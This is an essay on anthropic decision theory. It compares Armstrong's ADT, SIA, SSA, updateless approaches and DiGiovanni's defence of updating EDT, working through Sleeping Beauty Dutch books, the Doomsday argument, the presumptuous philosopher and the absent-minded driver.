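In Armstrong's example of agents who differ, the Beauties are all devoted to the same cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which makes the coupon worth 5p more to her. At prices below £2/3, each Beauty should buy whether or not she likes the colour, and above about 72p she should refuse either way. In those ranges the assumption "we will decide the same way" is self-confirming, so the agents can count both purchases, as identical copies would.

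Between the two limits, the linking fails. If the price is 68p and each Beauty assumes that the other will do as she does, one who likes the colour will buy and one who doesn't will refuse, so the assumption will be false half the time. Without that assumption, each counts only her own coupon, which is worth at most 55p to her, so both refuse, and their decisions match only because neither relied on their matching.

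Armstrong says the theory is unfinished here. Agents with different tastes may prefer different linkings, since each linking divides the gains differently, and choosing between them is a negotiation. He assumes that the agents have an agreed way to settle it. He also does not work out what to do when a linking is likely but not certain, or whether the Beauties should agree on one before or after they find out whether they like the colour. He therefore makes weaker claims about ADT for agents who differ than about the prices he derives from his three principles.

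### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom devised the best-known objection to SIA. Suppose physics gives us two equally likely theories, one in which the universe has a trillion observers and another in which it has a trillion trillion trillion. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. Under SIA, the larger universe is a trillion trillion times more probable, and the philosopher will bet on it at those odds, even against strong experimental evidence.

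Armstrong first points out that the number of philosophers matters. If each universe contained only one, an observer would be a trillion trillion times more likely to exist in the larger universe but less likely, by the same factor, to be its philosopher, so the two effects would cancel. The example therefore has one philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one, all facing the same bet.

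If the philosopher is a total utilitarian, then under ADT he should accept the long odds. He believes the theories equally likely, but his decision is linked with all the others', so a win in the large universe is a win for a trillion trillion people, and he cares about every one of them. His bet is no stranger than other cases where expected utility favours tiny chances of huge gains.

Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher doesn't care about the other winners and so bets at even odds, but according to Armstrong's own table this holds only for psychological selfishness. A physically selfish philosopher is sure to exist in the large universe, but the single philosopher in the small one is almost certainly somebody else, whose losses he doesn't mind. If he stakes *s* on the large universe to win *w*, his expected gain is ½*w* − ½*s*/*N*, where *N* is a trillion trillion, so he will stake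 up to *N* times what he stands to win. He bets exactly like the total utilitarian, though he cares only about himself. His values can still explain his bets, since he counts losses in most small universes at zero, but concern for others no longer makes the bets look reasonable.

*Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* offers a different diagnosis for people who want a probability. Suppose you think it equally likely that life exists on all of a trillion planets or on exactly one. Finding yourself alive on a particular planet then favours the first theory by a trillion to one. That ratio comes from the prior, because "exactly one" covers a trillion possibilities, one per planet, and each started with a trillionth of the probability of "all". If each planet instead has an independent 50% chance of life, your existence raises the expected number of inhabited planets by only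 half a planet. This is a good warning about priors, but it does not remove the problem in Bostrom's case, where even odds between the two theories are part of the setup.

### The Doomsday argument

SSA has its own uncomfortable consequence. Someone who reasons as a random member of all humans who will ever live should consider early extinction more likely than they would from the ordinary evidence about wars or asteroids alone. This is because people alive today are fairly typical in birth order if humanity dies out soon, but extraordinarily early if it lasts for ages and grows.

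ADT deals in decisions, so Armstrong looks for a choice that would show this fear. An event X has probability *p* and would ensure humanity's survival. Another event, Y, also has probability *p* but has nothing to do with survival. The agent may have a coupon that pays £1 on X or one that pays £1 on Y. A total utilitarian is indifferent. An average utilitarian divides the money by everyone who ever lives, a number Ω if humanity survives and a smaller number ω if it does not. The coupons are worth

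X: *p*/Ω

Y: *p*[*p*/Ω + (1 − *p*)/ω]

and she prefers Y. With *p* = 1/2 and a surviving population 1,000 times larger, the coupon on Y is worth ½ + ½ · 1,000 = 500.5 times as much to her.

To an onlooker, this would look like dread. *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* shows that an onlooker who took her for a total utilitarian and inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that she gave survival a chance of 1 in 1,001. She actually gives it 1/2, and bets as she does because a pound raises the average less when more people share it.

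In an earlier post, *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong had found the same effect even when people know who they are. Each generation can consume a resource or save it for the next. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another generation, and each generation multiplies the number of people who have ever lived by 1.2. A total utilitarian saves if the resource will grow by a factor of more than 1.25, but an average utilitarian saves only if it will grow by a factor of more than 1.5. The average utilitarian acts more pessimistically because she divides by the population, and ADT can make this effect stronger or weaker.

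SIA also has a Doomsday argument, which Armstrong credits to Katja Grace. It concerns the Great Filter, whatever keeps the universe from filling with life. SIA gives more weight to worlds with many civilisations at humanity's stage, which suggests that the filter still lies ahead. In Armstrong's version, an early and a late filter are equally likely, and each civilisation can pay to protect itself. Suppose an early filter leaves one civilisation and a late one leaves 99. A civilisation that cares only about itself pays up to half of what protection would be worth against a filter it knew to be late. A total utilitarian civilisation whose decision is linked with the others' pays up to 99% of that amount, as if it were 99% sure that the filter is late.

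A reader asked Armstrong whether people should then behave as though the risk of extinction were higher. He answered that consistent average utilitarians should, total utilitarians should not, and selfish people were "more tricky". If he is right, the Doomsday argument gives no one a reason to expect extinction sooner, but average utilitarians would care less about benefits that depend on survival.

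### Which probabilities remain

In the comments on *The doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong wrote that he rejected the notion of anthropic probabilities. A reader asked whether this would affect everyday life, since there might always be a Boltzmann brain somewhere, a brain assembled by random fluctuations with the same thoughts as yours. Armstrong replied that a 50% chance that such a copy exists is a legitimate probability. But he refused to say which of the two you are, writing that you are both and control what both do. If somebody insisted on a probability, he would ask what they needed it for.

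Armstrong also kept the probabilities that an outside observer would assign, such as 1/2 for Beauty's coin. The reader thought this an awkward way to smuggle in probabilities from elsewhere, because an outsider's beliefs depend on which universe the outsider observes. The objection is fair for Boltzmann brains, where the nature of the universe is itself in doubt, but it has little force for Beauty, because the researchers have told her about the coin. Armstrong answered that SSA and SIA need the same starting probabilities before they can adjust them, so ADT assumes nothing extra.

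Copies cause trouble for anyone who wants to assign anthropic probabilities. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* describes a coin toss after which you are duplicated immediately on tails, or after a minute on heads. For the first minute, SIA gives tails odds of two to one, because there are two of you on tails and one on heads. After that, there are two of you either way, and the odds are even. You can predict this change even though you will learn nothing about the coin in the meantime. A Beauty who follows ADT keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 throughout and uses her values to decide what each purchase is worth.

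SIA also has difficulty with infinite universes. *III anthropic reasoning has issues with infinite worlds* explains that if every possible observation occurs infinitely often, SIA never updates on anything. Armstrong sees it as an advantage of ADT that it still works with infinitely many observers, provided that utilities are bounded or the agent has finitely many options. But having finitely many options does not seem to be enough without bounded utilities. A total utilitarian with infinitely many copies on both heads and tails must weigh an infinite gain against an infinite loss, and having only two options does not help her compare them.

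Armstrong (2021), in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, was friendlier to SIA than he had been in the Doomsday post four years earlier. He wrote that Sleeping Beauty misleads people into thinking that anthropic reasoning is all about duplicates. If you have no exact duplicate, SIA just multiplies the probability of each theory by the chance that you would exist if it were true, as an outsider would on learning that you exist. This is a smaller change than it may seem, because in 2017 he refused to say which of several near-identical agents you are, and here there is only one.

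*Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* gives a second answer to the Doomsday argument, in terms of belief. It compares humanity to someone rowing across a lake that may be 200 metres, 10 kilometres or 100 kilometres wide. At any of these widths, she was certain not to have reached the far shore after 50 metres, so she has learnt nothing about which lake she is on. It would be a mistake for her to favour the smallest lake on the grounds that 50 metres would be unusually early in a crossing of the others.

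## The case for updating on who and when you are

Dai and Armstrong both have Beauty act on the probabilities she held on Sunday. The evidential thirder agrees with them that Beauty's choices at different wakings are linked, but thinks she should change her probabilities when she wakes, and so pays up to 80p for a coupon worth 67p. In 2010 Rachael Briggs used this overpayment to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that Beauty accepts one at a time and that together lose her money however the coin lands. In the table, *e* is a small sum that makes each bet slightly attractive.

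| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | 15 + 2*e* | −15 + *e* |
| Waking bet, Monday | −20 + *e* | 5 + *e* |
| Waking bet, Tuesday | asleep | 5 + *e* |
| Total | −5 + 3*e* | −5 + 3*e* |

On Sunday the first bet is worth ½(15 + 2*e*) − ½(15 − *e*) = (3/2)*e*, so anyone who thinks the coin is fair will take it. When she wakes, Beauty gives tails 2/3 and reckons that on tails she wins twice:

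⅓(−20 + *e*) + ⅔ · 2(5 + *e*) = (5/3)*e*.

She also takes the waking bet and loses 5 − 3*e* overall, whichever way the coin fell. A Beauty who chose her policy on Sunday would value the waking bet at ½(−20 + *e*) + ½ · 2(5 + *e*) = −5 + (3/2)*e* and refuse it. Causal thirders and evidential halfers also refuse it.

The researcher Paul Christiano raises a similar objection, using an example in which the agent is not certain to lose money. An agent thinks a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, then checks it with a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator shows "true", so the agent updates to 99%. Many copies of the agent across a large universe are running the same check, and the agent cares about all of them equally. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies will see "true" and bet as the agent does, but if it is false, only 1% will. The agent therefore multiplies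 its odds of 99 to 1 by another 99, giving 9,801 to 1, and will risk $1,000 to win $1, even though the calculator is wrong one time in a hundred. Christiano concludes that the agent has counted its copies twice, once in its beliefs and once in its choice. As in the green and red rooms, the number of people is the same in both worlds.

### Why an updater might take both bets

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) defends the agent that makes both adjustments. DiGiovanni begins with what Beauty can choose and when. If she can bind herself on Sunday, before she has anything to update on, she sees that the two bets together lose money and commits to taking only the first, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't bind herself, she wakes with the Sunday bet already made and only has to decide on the waking bet.

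An example with *e* = $1 supports his case. Beauty now assigns tails a probability of 2/3, so she regards the Sunday bet as a mistake. If she refuses the waking bet, her expected return is ⅓ · $17 − ⅔ · $14 ≈ −$3.67. If she accepts, she loses $2 for certain. By her own probabilities, accepting reduces her expected loss, and telling her that the two bets together were a bad idea gives her no reason to refuse.

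DiGiovanni sees no reason for Beauty to go back to Sunday's probabilities. If she is awake and has made no prior commitment, he thinks she should ask how likely the actual world is to be a heads world or a tails world, and what her choice implies in each. On his view, the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". He compares this to counterfactual mugging, where he thinks an agent should commit to paying if it gets the chance beforehand, but need not pay if it first hears of the game when Omega asks for the money.

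The comparison is limited because the person facing Omega knows how the coin landed, while Beauty doesn't, and waking rules out neither heads nor tails for her. She disagrees with her Sunday self only because she now assigns tails a probability of 2/3, so the defence must justify that probability.

DiGiovanni offers an argument for updating that doesn't mention bets. He says that how strongly your evidence supports a world depends on how likely you were to exist in it and how likely you were, given that you exist there, to be one of the observers with this evidence. If you could equally well have been any observer in that world, the second probability is the share of its observers who have your evidence. The result is SSA, with every moment of every observer in the reference class, if you assume you were certain to exist in either world, and SIA if you assume your chance of existing rises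 with the number of observers. A commenter objected that DiGiovanni had just assumed that you could equally well have been any observer. He calls the assumption plausible but admits some sympathy for the view that denies it. On that view, whose holders are called double halfers, you rule out worlds where nobody has your evidence and change nothing else, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2 even after Beauty learns that it is Monday.

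His best argument, and I think the hardest for his critics to answer, is that beliefs about a coin should not depend on what one values. The argument would be weak if made only in the first person.

The charge of double counting applies only to agents who follow EDT and care about their copies. A causal thirder refuses the waking bet, and so does an evidential thirder who cares only about money won at the present waking. If betting losses could show that a belief was wrong, someone undecided between CDT and EDT would have to update partially, and would have to revise her probability for a coin whenever she came to care more about her copies. DiGiovanni knows of no other subject where beliefs should depend on values in this way. The argument does not apply to Armstrong, because his agents change their prices when their values change but keep the probability of heads at 1/2.

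Opponents of updating hold that an agent should make the choice that was best ex ante, even if the agent never committed to it. DiGiovanni concedes that he can't show someone who takes this principle as basic to be wrong. He argues only that the Dutch book does not support it, since a loss spread over Sunday and Monday counts against Monday's choice only if that choice ought to fit Sunday's plan. Both sides agree that Beauty should bind herself on Sunday if she can, but they disagree about whether she should act as though she had made a promise when she hadn't.

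Committing to a plan in advance is also a less reliable safeguard than the Briggs case suggests. Another critic describes a lottery ticket that costs $10 and has a 1% chance of paying $100 to a charity. The agent can plan to make 1,000 copies of itself if it wins, all in its current state of mind. Under this plan, the winning world holds 1,001 observers like it and the losing world holds one, so SIA puts the chance of winning at 10.01/11, or 91%. The agent therefore values the ticket at $91, although the expected payout is $1, and would gladly commit to the plan. DiGiovanni accepts that such an agent can "manage the anthropic news" and finds this counterintuitive, but he thinks EDT has equally strange consequences in cases without copies.

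He also cites Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality as a precedent. On Hedden's view, what you should think at one moment does not directly depend on what you thought at another, and your other selves have no more authority over you than strangers do. Builes argues in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* that this view supports double halfers. Suppose Beauty measures the error of her probability *h* for heads by its squared distance from the truth. Minimising her total error over all wakings means minimising ½(1 − *h*)² + ½ · 2*h*², which gives 1/3, while minimising her average error per waking gives 1/2. But the total depends on whether the Tuesday waking is hers or a duplicate's, which should not matter under time-slice rationality. If Builes is right, a Beauty who gives her Sunday self no special authority has less reason to move to 1/3, and she would refuse the waking bet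 if she didn't move.

### When refusing to update goes wrong

Double halfers who follow EDT can lose money too. DiGiovanni reads a 2024 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer as proving that such a double halfer chooses what is best ex ante under two conditions. Other agents must have exactly the same evidence as the double halfer if and only if they make the same choice, and the double halfer must value their payoffs as much as her own. The first condition fails if an agent with the same evidence chooses differently, or if an agent with different evidence makes the same choice. Selfish copies don't meet the second condition.

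DiGiovanni's own example, adapted from one by Joe Carlsmith, has agents with the same evidence who may choose differently. Ten people stand in separate cubicles. On heads, one of them, picked at random, gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone in red can accept a deal that pays $(1 + *C*) on heads and costs $1 on tails. Before the toss, accepting is worth

½ · (1/10)(1 + *C*) − ½ · 1

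to each person, which is negative whenever *C* is below 9.

A double halfer who finds herself wearing red reasons that somebody was going to wear red either way, so she keeps her probability of heads at 1/2. If she is sure the others will choose as she does, and cares about them all, she weighs $(1 + *C*) against $10 and gets the right answer. But people who reason alike may still differ in ways they aren't aware of. Suppose she thinks that if she accepts, only five of the other nine will too, so she weighs $(1 + *C*) against $6. If *C* is 7, she expects a gain of ½ · 8 − ½ · 6 = $1, but if everyone in red accepts, the group loses $1 on average.

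Updating doesn't help an evidential agent with these doubts. SIA lowers her probability of heads to 1/11, and she then refuses every deal with *C* below 59, including many good ones. The thirder who follows CDT counts only her own dollar and refuses only deals with *C* below 9, which is the correct threshold. Anyone who picks a policy before the toss uses the same threshold. The example therefore counts against double halfers who follow EDT, but not against UDT.

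Conitzer built a case of the opposite kind, in which agents with different evidence make the same choice. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and sees only the colour of her room. One coin flip decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room isn't grey.

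| Monday, then Tuesday | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | 9 + 9 | 9 + 9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In a white room, Beauty can rule out the last column. Each of the other three columns contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders agree that these columns are equally likely. The evidential reasoner assumes that she would make the same choice in a black room, because only the colour differs, and expects ⅔ · 18 − ⅓ · 24 = +4. She accepts and loses 2 for certain. The causal reasoner counts only the current bet, expects ⅔ · 9 − ⅓ · 24 = −2, and refuses.

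The evidential reasoner goes wrong because, when she sees a white room, she counts her black-room bets only in the worlds where they win. She never sees a white room in the world where a black-room bet loses, so she has already ruled that world out. She could escape the trap by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer answers that we can add a brain scan showing that colour doesn't influence her decisions, and that the trap works even if she is only 99% sure that her choices match.

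He takes the case as evidence against EDT, but one could equally blame the step of ruling out worlds, even though that step looks modest. An agent that keeps all four columns at their original weights values the waking bets at ½ · 18 − ½ · 24 = −3 and refuses them. UDT1.1 does the same when it compares whole policies, so it updates even less than the double halfer does.

### The absent-minded driver

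The argument between the two camps can hide how often they recommend the same thing. In a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, a driver must pass two identical exits and can't remember, at either of them, whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, the trip is worth

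4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, for an expected 4/3.

Suppose a driver who follows CDT and SIA expects to keep to this policy. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so when he finds himself at an exit, he gives the first 3/5 and the second 2/5. Leaving is worth 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 1.6. If he continues at the first exit, he will reach the second and follow his policy there, which is worth ⅓ · 4 + ⅔ · 1 = 2. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 1.6. Both acts look equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. (The figure exceeds 4/3 because he gives extra weight to trips on which he gets as far as the second exit.)

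Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves that this holds generally. Her agent makes a series of choices, seeing only its current observation each time and remembering nothing. If its best policy is changed by shifting a little probability from one act to another at a single observation, the change in expected utility is the gain from switching in each situation that produces the observation, multiplied by how often the agent expects to be in that situation. Those expected frequencies, scaled to sum to 1, are the SIA probabilities. If a causal reasoner using them preferred some other act, shifting probability to that act would improve a policy that was already the best, which is impossible.

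The converse fails, because a policy can resist every small change without being the best. If the driver's payoffs are changed to 1, 0 and 2, he should always continue, for a payoff of 2. But if he expects to leave at every exit, he is sure that he is at the first one. Leaving gets him 1, while continuing would take him to the second exit, where he expects to leave with 0. So he leaves, because under CDT he cannot change his choice at both exits together. An evidential driver can change both, since he takes his choice at one exit to hold at the other. In the comments on Taylor's post, Oesterheld added a matching theorem that the best policy is also acceptable to a double halfer who follows EDT, as long as she treats only exact copies as choosing with her.

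Taylor's result covers predictors that work by running a copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind an open box containing $1,000. A causal reasoner normally takes both boxes. But if she thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation, taking only the closed box is better by ½ · 1,000,000 − ½ · 1,000 = $499,500. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this approach to agents who merely resemble each other. It works when the other agent's behaviour varies smoothly with one's own, but when that behaviour can jump, in some cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will make CDT agree with the best policy.

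It can require peculiar beliefs. In one example, a woman must choose whether to testify against a twin who reasons much as she does, and under the model she must believe with probability 6/7 that she is a simulation her twin is running. Someone who shares DiGiovanni's view that beliefs need grounds of their own will find that hard to accept, even if the belief leads to a good choice.

There is now a Dutch book against each of the four pairings of halfer or thirder beliefs with causal or evidential decision theory. Briggs's works against evidential thirders, and Conitzer's works against both evidential halfers and evidential thirders. Christopher Hitchcock's older one works against causal halfers, and Korzukhin published one against causal thirders in 2020. Zhang blames CDT for Hitchcock's result, because it lets Beauty treat her other waking self as free to choose differently. Since every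 pairing is open to some sure loss, Dutch books are a poor way to determine the right probability for heads. They give better support to the ex ante principle, because an agent that compares whole policies by its prior can always refuse every bet, and so will never choose a policy it knows will lose.

### Which prior?

This leaves open which prior the agent should use. Beauty's is easy to identify because the experiment starts on Sunday with a fair coin. In a discussion under DiGiovanni's post, Dai pointed out that agents who foresee conflicts with their later selves will tend to make themselves updateless, so most moments of most agents' lives will come after that change. He found it odd that updating could be correct if hardly any agents do it. DiGiovanni replied that an agent should bind itself to the prior it has when it makes the change. It would keep everything it had learnt by then,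 including what it learnt from being who it is, and refuse only later updates.

Dai then asked what makes that moment special. You might resolve today that if you ever decide updatelessness is right, you will adopt it with respect to today's prior. If you later decide that it is, you could reflect that if you had known about the idea at fifteen, you would have made the same resolution with the prior you had then. It was an accident that you didn't, and you can correct it now by acting as if you had. DiGiovanni answered that there is nothing to correct, because he does not share the point of view of a hypothetical earlier self, even if that self might have wanted him to choose differently. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have that kind of power over them.

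DiGiovanni has the easier position here, because he values commitments for what they will do for him from now on, which gives him a reason to start now. Someone who holds that choices should be best ex ante has to say which earlier point to judge them from. An earlier prior removes more conflicts between one's selves, but it belongs to a self who knew less and could foresee fewer of the situations it was deciding for. Dai did not claim to have an answer. He wrote that people can't settle the matter by asking what their decision theory recommends, because they don't run on one with a well-defined algorithm.

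In March 2026 DiGiovanni published a more general argument, *How to not do decision theory backwards*. He objects to starting from a verdict that seems obvious, such as cooperating with one's copy, and then adopting whatever theory gives that verdict. A verdict is only a claim that one has good reasons for an act, so those reasons have to hold up without appeal to the verdict. Some people justify cooperation by saying that you are your decision algorithm, and that your copies are the same algorithm. DiGiovanni replies, "It seems like I'm just, well, a human", and asks for independent grounds for thinking otherwise. He suggests that the same complaint undermines most Dutch book arguments, because they identify a problem with a pattern of choices across several situations but not with the beliefs or values behind any one choice. An agent worried about sure losses can make commitments without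 changing its beliefs.

This is a fair objection to anyone who rejects SIA only because of the bets it leads to. It is weaker against the ex ante principle, because DiGiovanni's own examples of possible reasons include the apparent irrationality of being inconsistent over time. Someone who finds that reason compelling in itself can refuse the waking bet without reasoning backwards from the loss.
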